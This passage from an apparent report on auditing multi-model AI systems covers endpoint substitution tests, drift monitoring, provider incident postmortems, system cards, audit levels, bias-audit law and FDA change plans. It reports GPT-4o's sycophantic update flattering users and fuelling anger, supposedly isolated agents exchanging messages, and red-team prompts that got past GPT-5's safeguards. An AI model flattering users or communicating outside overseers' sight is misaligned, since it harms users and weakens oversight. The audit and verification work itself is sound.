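Chishti and colleagues cite the fall in working code as drift "without any version change", but the study they cite compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side. Customers who requested the March version by name would have kept it until OpenAI withdrew it, which at the time happened after a few months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a later experiment that is a better example of an unannounced change. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a single model name that the provider can point at new versions. By the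 second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. According to the paper, neither this experiment nor earlier ones reported how small a change their methods could detect.

### Whether a provider serves the model it names

A company that rents a model sends requests to an online address called an endpoint. Several providers may offer endpoints for the same openly published model, and a provider can save money by altering its copy, for example by storing the weights less precisely.

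Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model. Software then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the two texts match. The distance between the endpoint and the copy is

(average matches within the copy's answers) + (average matches within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

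Suppose two answers from the copy match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the endpoint match at 14, and an answer from the copy and one from the endpoint match at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the endpoint served the same model as the copy, the three averages would be nearly equal and the distance close to zero. The tester then calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance of 6 or more.

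In trials with known alterations, the test had a median power of 77.4% with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. One of the endpoints, from Perplexity, differed from Meta's model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.

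A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. But when the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on code, the test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. The insurer could therefore notice that a supplier had retrained a specialist even if the insurer's test prompts were unrelated to the specialist's task.

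Unofficial resellers are a riskier source of models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 but don't document where they get it. The researchers found these services' addresses in the code for 187 academic papers. They audited 24 endpoints from three of the services by fingerprinting, which means asking each endpoint chosen questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar.

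At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the model that the reseller named. In a separate check on models whose identity the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the 11 mismatches.

Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 behaved most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four cases the closest match was a newer or larger model from the advertised family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller is unlikely to make that swap to save money, so faulty routing or a mistaken fingerprint is more likely.

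The most useful finding for an auditor is that a provider can apparently serve the model it names and still deliver a much worse service. All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet their accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but the three endpoints agreed with Google's answers at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%, which suggests that they had something in common.

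These percentages don't apply to established cloud companies. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished the paper. An insurer would be more likely to buy from companies like those in the 2024 audit, which covers older models.

### Watching a hosted model for changes

Checking an endpoint once shows only what it served that day. The insurer would need to repeat the check to learn when a rented letter-writing model changed.

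In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that regularly sends an endpoint the same prompts, compares the new answers with earlier ones, and divides the endpoint's history into stable periods separated by changes. They monitored one model at several providers and found substantial differences in stability, both between providers and within a single provider over time.

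Frequent checks of every model can become expensive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduce the cost by choosing prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied. A setting called temperature controls how much the model's choice depends on chance and how much on the tokens' scores. If only two tokens have a realistic chance, the first appears with probability

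p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Here d is the first token's lead in score over the second, and T is the temperature. When T = 0.01 and d = 0, each token appears half of the time. If an update then raises d to 0.05, the first token appears 99.3% of the time. But if the update had instead lowered d from 1 to 0.95, the first token would appear practically every time both before and after, and nobody could detect the change from the answers.

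To find near-ties, the tester sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues needed fewer than 1,500 requests to do this on most of the services they tried. Later checks need only a few requests. If an input used to produce two answers equally often and now gives the same one ten times in a row, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 512. The researchers report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods, and they ran it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

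The method's sensitivity is also a drawback, because a harmless hardware change can trigger it. Its best use is therefore to decide when to rerun the regression tests. It can also miss a change that affects only some requests. If a faulty router misrouted 0.8% of requests, a check of ten requests would include a misrouted one only about 8% of the time.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Incident reports can give causes that these measurements do not establish. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

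The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This resembles an interaction failure, although the changes went into training one model, not separate components. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any attempt to retrain the model with one change left out, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

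The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and a trial that measures user approval is a poor way to detect it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted only about five days, probably because the fault showed in ordinary conversations and the old version was still available.

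### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in its service in August and September 2025. All three were in the software that runs its Claude models, not in the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in detail.

The first began on 5 August, when a router started to send about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The router tended to keep sending a user's requests to the same server, so some people had far more trouble than others.

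Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and release to a small group first. They missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early stage would have been especially hard to detect. Suppose a model answers 95% of benchmark questions correctly, and misrouting makes half of the correct answers it affects wrong. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, accuracy falls by 0.38 percentage points. Detecting this drop with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power would take about 42,000 questions per version. At a rate of 16%, accuracy falls by 7.6 points, and about 170 questions per version are enough. The questions would also have to pass through the live router. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

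The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August. It occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been unlikely, so a few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third fault was older. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it fixed what it believed to be the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular kind of chip. The same prompt could then succeed on one request and fail on the next. Something similar could happen at the insurer if a team deleted an old date-conversion rule because the new document reader no longer seemed to need it.

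Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only in late August. Because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms, the reports seemed to contradict one another. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so an auditor who tested Claude through Google would almost certainly have found nothing. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, states in its 12 September entry that the company had identified the causes.

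Three months later, Anthropic fixed another routing fault much faster. Its *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that on 14 December 2025 a wrong network setting prevented requests from reaching the models, and that Anthropic restored the service in 78 minutes. Failed requests are easy to count, but a misrouted request still produces an answer, and someone has to notice that the answer is worse.

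### Changes around an unchanged model

In April 2026, after weeks of user complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic published a similar account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the models. Customers who called the models directly, without Claude Code or two related products, were unaffected, so an auditor who tested the models that way would have missed all three changes.

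On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning a model does before it answers, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, less reasoning had led to slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change, but many disliked it, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software also deleted reasoning at every later turn in that session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later gave two versions of its automated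 reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, and Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short after several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop from this line. Anthropic says the instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

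The table shows how long each fault described in the three accounts lasted. For faults that Anthropic fixed in stages, the duration ends at the first fix.

| Fault | Introduced | First fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
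| Dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 or 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

If the insurer took 15 days to find a fault, it would have replaced 20 other models in the meantime.

Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. A company can also be wrong about the boundaries of its system. In a July 2026 test, agents that OpenAI believed were isolated exchanged messages.

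### Faults that nobody reports

User complaints helped reveal every fault in the table, and companies mostly publish accounts of problems that users have already noticed. Simon Willison (2025), who writes about software, called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin" and said several journalists had already contacted him about the story. OpenAI published a fuller account two days later. It covers only one of the five major updates OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say whether the others had faults.

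The record therefore over-represents faults that are widespread, easy to see and annoying to people who complain in public. Programmers who use Claude Code all day can tell when it gets worse, and Willison (2026) observed that two months of their complaints had real causes. But complaints can also be mistaken. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* mentions that people may notice more of a chatbot's limits the longer they use it, which would make an unchanged model seem to get worse. The durations in the table have a similar bias, because a fault that nobody finds has no recorded end date.

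The insurer's date error would be easy to miss in this way. On the earlier assumptions, it would turn about 1.5% of valid claims into refusals, or roughly 1,500 a month. Suppose the insurer normally receives 200 appeals a month, and 4% of people with a wrong refusal appeal. A full month of the error would add 60 appeals, which someone would probably notice. But if, after eight days, the insurer installed a new coverage checker that happened to read the dates correctly, it would have wrongly refused only 400 claims, and the 16 extra appeals would look like ordinary variation. The other 384 policyholders would have no reason to suspect a fault, and the insurer would have no incident to report.

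Outside researchers couldn't fill this gap by sending thousands of prompts, as they do with public chatbots and rented models, because they can't submit test claims to an insurer's private system. For fleets like this one, the evidence would have to come from the company's own records or from an auditor with access to them.

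## What current AI audits examine and what they leave out

An audit of a composite system has to establish which components are running, whether each does its task, whether they behave acceptably together, and whether those findings will still hold after the next update. How much of this an existing audit practice covers depends mostly on whether it examines a model, a product, a company or a set of procedures. Some auditors get access to a company's own records, and AI developers publish their own test results.

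### System cards

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new AI product and reports its own safety tests. It isn't strictly an audit, because the developer chooses the tests and judges the results, but it is often the only account of testing available to customers.

In its launch post, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a unified system in which a router picks a model for each request. The system card mostly treats the models separately. It gives safety results for the fast model, gpt-5-main, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and puts the smaller versions in an appendix. It has no separate figures for how well the router chose between models.

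This matters because the results for two models don't determine the result for the system. Suppose the fast model gives an unacceptable answer to 2% of sensitive requests and the reasoning model to 0.5%. If the router sends 80% of these requests to the fast model, the system fails on 1.7% of them. If it sends 20%, the system fails on 0.8%. These figures assume that each model does as well on the requests it receives as on the test set, which is doubtful when the router sorts requests by difficulty. OpenAI kept training the router after launch, so the split could change without a new card.

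Some tests did cover several layers of safeguards at once. The UK government's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5's protections against biological misuse. It found several prompts that got past gpt-5-thinking's own refusals but produced output that a separate monitor flagged. It also found one that evaded every layer. Testing the model alone could not have shown which outputs the monitor would catch.

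*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI's presentation makes it unclear what "the model" is, because the product's name also covers routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning settings. An audit finding that "GPT-5 passed" could therefore refer to one of its models or to the whole system.

OpenAI kept the same division in its later documents. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, again with an "Auto" setting that routes each request. The system card addendum (OpenAI, 2025) gives updated safety figures for the new model versions and refers readers to the original card for most of the safeguards. Willison complained that the addendum barely explains what its main internal benchmark tests, beyond category names such as "extremism". An outside auditor couldn't rerun such a benchmark or judge whether it resembled the auditor's own use.

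An earlier addendum comes closer to a regression test. OpenAI compared the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5's default model with the one it launched on 3 October, which it had changed to respond better to people in distress. It used language models to grade both versions on the same safety criteria. The addendum is dated 27 October, so customers had been using the new version for 24 days before they could read the comparison.

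### A card for a system with a fallback

Anthropic's 2026 card, by contrast, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, classifiers screened every prompt before it reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged prompts instead. Customers who called Fable 5 directly from software got a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback.

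In its launch post, Anthropic reports that its automated alignment assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 will behave similarly because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. This inference is reasonable for answers that Fable 5 writes itself, and the result for Opus 4.8 gives some reassurance about the fallback's answers. But neither result covers a task that one model begins and the other finishes.

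Such handovers are common on at least one benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of the card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5's score therefore measures the two models and the classifiers together. It was slightly below Mythos 5's, and the card attributes the gap to the fallback. Unofficial notes at jc-aiwiki say that most of the card's other evaluations used Mythos 5 without the fallback. They also say that more than 95% of sessions stay with the stronger model, so the benchmark probably triggered the safeguards much more often than ordinary use does.

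Outside testers had trouble telling which model they were testing. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry but didn't mention it in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to separate the two models' work. The notes at jc-aiwiki also describe a safeguard that users could not see. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic limited Fable 5's abilities without switching to a fallback model or notifying users, for instance by altering the prompt. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

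Anthropic later replaced the hidden safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model and revised the card. The change log entry lists four changes, including a new description of the safeguard and the removal of a footnote about the alignment of models with the old safeguard. The new description helps an auditor identify the configuration, but all four changes concern wording and none adds a test result.

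Anthropic says on its help page that it has kept revising the safeguards since launch. According to its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, the new safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as before but will allow vulnerability discovery in source code. Claude Opus 5.5 has its own fallback. Anthropic says the model passes flagged questions about frontier model development to Opus 5 but refuses outright when someone tries to extract its internal reasoning.

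Suppose the insurer's letter writer ran on a model with such a fallback, and a claim that mentioned an infection set off the biology classifier. A different model would then write that letter, in a style the insurer had not tested. To notice the switch, the insurer would have to log which model answered each request and include some such claims in its tests.

### Outside testing and AVERI's four levels

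Developers also invite outsiders to test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reviewed this practice as it stood in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and some system cards didn't name them. The evaluators concentrated on what models can do and gave little attention to safeguards across a whole product. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without letting outsiders assess it again.

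The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is OpenAI's former policy chief and the founder of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits but doesn't perform them.

| Level | Typical length | Access | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
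|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus limited internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some internals of key systems, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
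| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper describes its cost figures as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and describes the two higher levels as infeasible for now.

The levels differ most in whether the auditor can be sure of having examined the right systems. The paper warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and overlooks a riskier one. A developer may also have research models, preview versions for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An AAL-1 auditor accepts this risk and relies heavily on what the company says. At AAL-2, auditors check that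 the models they tested are the ones in service, for example by comparing statistical signatures of their output. They also reproduce some of the company's tests.

A similar mistake can occur with security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights exposed. If a thief copies the weights, the filters and usage limits that the auditor tested don't apply to the copy.

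The proposal covers updates in more detail than any of the other practices. Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and route to users it depends on, and would lapse or go under review after a material change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor behaviour automatically in between.

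According to the paper, nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. For a fleet, the certificate's usefulness would depend largely on that definition. If every model replacement counted, the insurer's certificate would lapse about every 18 hours. If only replacements of the insurer's ten riskiest models counted, it would last about three days. But if the document reader were not among those ten, the certificate would still have been valid on the day the date error began.

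How auditors are paid is another unsolved problem, because an auditor that depends on a company for future work may hesitate to report bad news, even if its fee doesn't depend on the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a short commentary on *Frontier AI Auditing*, notes that the proposal still leaves open who will perform the audits and on what basis.

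### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must check each tool no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The central measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women, the selection rates are 25% and 20%. The impact ratio for women is

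0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8

The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two by dividing the group's rate by the highest rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

This audit counts the whole tool's outcomes, regardless of how many models produced them, so it could reveal a bias that arises only when a résumé reader and a ranking model work together. But it covers nothing else, including whether the tool chooses suitable people or treats older applicants fairly. The auditor also doesn't have to list the components. A supplier could replace the résumé reader the day after the audit, and an employer could still rely on the published ratios for the rest of the year.

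Compliance appears to be low, but the rate is unknown. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that publishes nothing may therefore have no such tool, may have interpreted the definition narrowly, or may be ignoring the law.

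A later audit by New York's state comptroller suggests that the city did not check compliance carefully. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. A legal duty to audit therefore needs a public list of the systems it covers, or some other way for outsiders to tell which audits are missing.

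### Certificates and control lists

Companies can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and plan changes. A certification body checks whether the organisation has such a management system and follows it. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

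The certificate covers the organisation's procedures within a stated scope, but not whether any model works. At the insurer, a certifier might check that someone approves each new document reader and records the reason. That would help an auditor identify which reader was running on 20 April, but it wouldn't reveal that the reader and the coverage checker handled dates differently, unless the insurer's procedures included a test of the two together.

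Certification normally runs in three-year cycles with at least one audit visit a year. The insurer would make about 1,440 model replacements in a cycle, and its certificate could remain valid throughout. This isn't a defect in itself, because the certificate covers procedures, which change more slowly than models, but a customer can't rely on it as an assessment of the models in service.

The *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the industry organisation Cloud Security Alliance, require auditors to look more closely at individual models. The guidelines cover companies that develop and distribute models for others to build on. They call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. Auditors should check that the company has defined what triggers an extra audit, such as retraining or a new use.

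For a fleet, the most useful instruction is to first obtain a list of every model that the company developed or modified during the audit period, and check it against training logs and deployment records. The auditor then takes a representative sample and confirms that the company tested each model in it for vulnerability to attacks, privacy problems and bias before release. Other instructions require a record of what changed since the previous version, and new tests of models that the company has corrected.

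For the insurer, this would produce a list of about 480 model versions a year. Suppose the insurer had skipped the required tests for 24 of them. A random sample of 25 versions would miss all 24 about 27% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample about 55 to reduce that chance to 5%. Sampling only from the 40 models in service on the day of the visit would leave out most of the year's versions, including some that had already harmed policyholders.

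These guidelines also accept an ISO/IEC 42001 report as evidence, if the company has one. An auditor who relies on it should check its scope, since a certificate for one department is weak evidence about a model trained in another. An audit of a model provider cannot cover what customers later build. For example, the insurer could buy five models from five providers, each with a clean audit, and still be the first to run them together.

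### What the law requires

The main US laws on frontier AI rely more on disclosure than on outside audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to hire any. They must review their general safety framework at least once a year. The law therefore covers both models and their developers, with duties tied to releases and to the calendar. It doesn't cover a company that only deploys specialist models, such as the insurer.

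*Frontier AI Auditing* compared SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with its own list of risks. It judged that the two laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors more directly. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications, and given developers of certified products some protection in lawsuits over harm. Because the bill included applications, it could have covered a composite system. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. This would have improved audits that other laws required, without requiring any new ones.

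The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These arrangements apply to a company as a whole, and no court can enforce them.

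Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people cannot check compliance by hand in a system with dozens of models, because it will probably have changed by the time they finish. They propose two programs. An "Inspector" would continuously compare the system with the legal rules, and a "Mechanic" would repair any breach, after which the Inspector would check again. The Inspector would need complete, current information about every component, including those from untrusted suppliers. Marino and Lane note that verifying such information without direct access is still an open problem.

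The Mechanic would also add more updates. If it retrained the insurer's fraud scorer to remove a bias, the new version's effect on the letter writer would be untested. Rechecking the legal rules might not reveal a practical fault, such as a new score format that the letter writer misread. The proposal is a design with suggested benchmarks, so its accuracy is unknown. A program that records every component and version would be useful even if the automatic repairs never worked.

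### Faults between components and suppliers

Neumann and Singh criticize current practice more generally. They divide existing audits of language models into those that examine a model or one of its components and those that examine a finished application. Component studies usually change one part, such as a prompt or a filter, and keep the rest fixed. Application studies usually treat the whole application as a single unit. Neither kind follows what Neumann and Singh call a cascade, an effect that passes from one component to the next.

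They describe two sides of the problem, one of which is technical. A component may add information, change how a model behaves, personalise a request, remove content or reformat an answer, and each can alter what the next component does. For example, a system prompt may recommend a practice that a customer's instructions forbid. Each instruction could look sensible when tested separately, but the model that receives both becomes less stable.

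Control of an AI system can also be divided among several parties. In a customer-service chatbot, one company may supply the model, a second may host it, a third may add safety filters and company documents, and users may add their own preferences. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, each company may be able to show that its part passed its tests, but may not see enough of the other parts to reconstruct what happened.

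An auditor can test the finished application as a whole. A policyholder cares whether the insurer pays a valid claim, not which of five models caused a refusal. End-to-end tests also cover interactions between the components, however many there are. New York's bias audits take this approach.

Neumann and Singh accept that examining the application as a whole may avoid the problem of following every link, but they object that this shows an outcome without showing how it came about. For the broken wrist claim, an end-to-end test would show a wrong refusal, but not whether to change the document reader, the coverage checker or the agreement between their teams, or which supplier should pay for the repair. Neumann and Singh add that such tests can miss components that run only under particular conditions, and uses that the testers didn't foresee.

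This answer is strongest on repair and responsibility. Someone deciding only whether to accept a system today can often rely on outcomes alone, provided the test cases resemble real ones. But knowing the cause of an outcome also helps an auditor judge how long a test result will stay valid. If an auditor knows that a correct payment depended only on the reader, the checker and the payment model, they can still rely on that result after the letter writer is replaced. Without that knowledge, they can't tell which updates could affect the result, and would have to repeat the test after every one.

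Neumann and Singh illustrate their argument with cases but don't measure how many faults current audits miss. Studies of accidents in other industries support their general point. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on research into disasters such as the Challenger explosion to argue that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They consider tests of a model's accuracy, fairness or robustness necessary but not enough to show that the system around it is safe.

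One of their examples resembles the case of an auditor tempted to reuse old results. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 didn't need a fuller examination because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing didn't tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed. A supplier makes a similar argument, with much less at stake, when it offers the insurer a clean audit of its document reader that was done in another customer's system.

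To trace cascades, Neumann and Singh recommend recording how data changes at each point where components meet, and testing the same system in different configurations. This would require suppliers to share records they now keep private. Full disclosure would also be risky, because people who can read a system's safety instructions may find them easier to get around. The insurer could instead ask for a narrower contractual right that lets its auditor see each model's version, input and output for a disputed claim, but not the supplier's weights or prompts.

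### The practices compared

| Practice | Object | Which components are running | Each part's behaviour | Behaviour together | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | New models and their safeguards | Names the main models | Developer's own tests | Some tests | When the developer issues a new card or addendum |
| AAL-1 audit | One frontier system | Mostly the company's word | Limited tests | Limited tests | Findings soon out of date |
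| AAL-2 audit | Key systems and company practices | Checked against models in service | Deeper tests of a sample | Wider tests of safeguards | Some monitoring |
| Local Law 144 | A hiring tool | No | No | Outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity only | New audit each year |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management procedures | Procedures for keeping records | Procedures for testing | No direct test | Yearly visits, three-year cycle |
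| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Model provider | Full inventory | Test records for a sample | Not in customers' systems | Yearly and after significant changes |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer and its models | Names the model | Developer's risk summaries | No specific test | New report for a substantially modified model |

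## How medicine, banking and EU law approve changes to a model

Auditors of frontier AI haven't yet agreed on what counts as a material change, but regulators of medical devices and banks have long had to decide which changes need a new check, and the EU's AI Act contains a legal test. Most of these rules don't apply to an insurer's claims system, but applying them hypothetically to its 40 updates a month shows how well they would work for a system of many separately updated models.

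### Medical devices: approving a change before it exists

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a significantly changed version. This is awkward for makers who want to retrain a model every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

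The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, a company that sells software for marking possible wrist fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on new images so that it misses fewer fractures, and to extend it to a second make of X-ray machine. The company couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumours, because that would change the device's purpose.

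The methods part is the most detailed. The company might promise to test each new version on 1,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, with three radiologists deciding which show a fracture. A new version would have to find at least 94% of fractures overall and 92% in patients over 60, without raising more false alarms than the authorised version. The company couldn't release a version that failed any of these tests. It would also say how it would inform hospitals and watch for problems after release.

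In the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change and weighs the benefits and risks. The FDA also wants to know how the changes affect one another and what they do together. For example, retraining on images from the new machine could make the software worse at reading images from the old one.

The company therefore can't lower the thresholds for releasing a new version after a disappointing test without going back to the FDA. But it could still get a bad version through by trying often enough. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten independent attempts will pass about 40% of the time. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test images.

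The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the 2024 version kept most of the draft's rules but widened the title from machine learning to AI. A separate draft from August 2024 applies such plans to devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

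Suppose a regulator had approved the insurer's claims system with a plan of this kind, which allowed a new document reader each month if it copied at least 99% of dates correctly. The reader that caused the wrong refusal could have passed, because 04/03/2026 was a correct copy of the date on the invoice. If the plan had also required dates in year-month-day format, the same reader would have needed a new application for approval.

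New applications would be slow. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days of review time on a 510(k), the common application in which a maker shows that its device is equivalent to one already on the market. The insurer replaces about 120 models in that time. Even if only 5% of its 480 updates a year fell outside the plan, it would file 24 applications a year and have about six under review at any time.

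Assessing the collective impact of the changes would be even harder. The X-ray company has two planned changes and can test them separately and together. With one planned change to each of forty models, the insurer would have 780 pairs of changes to assess, and most of the new versions wouldn't exist when it wrote its plan.

### Banks: inventories, rankings and independent checks

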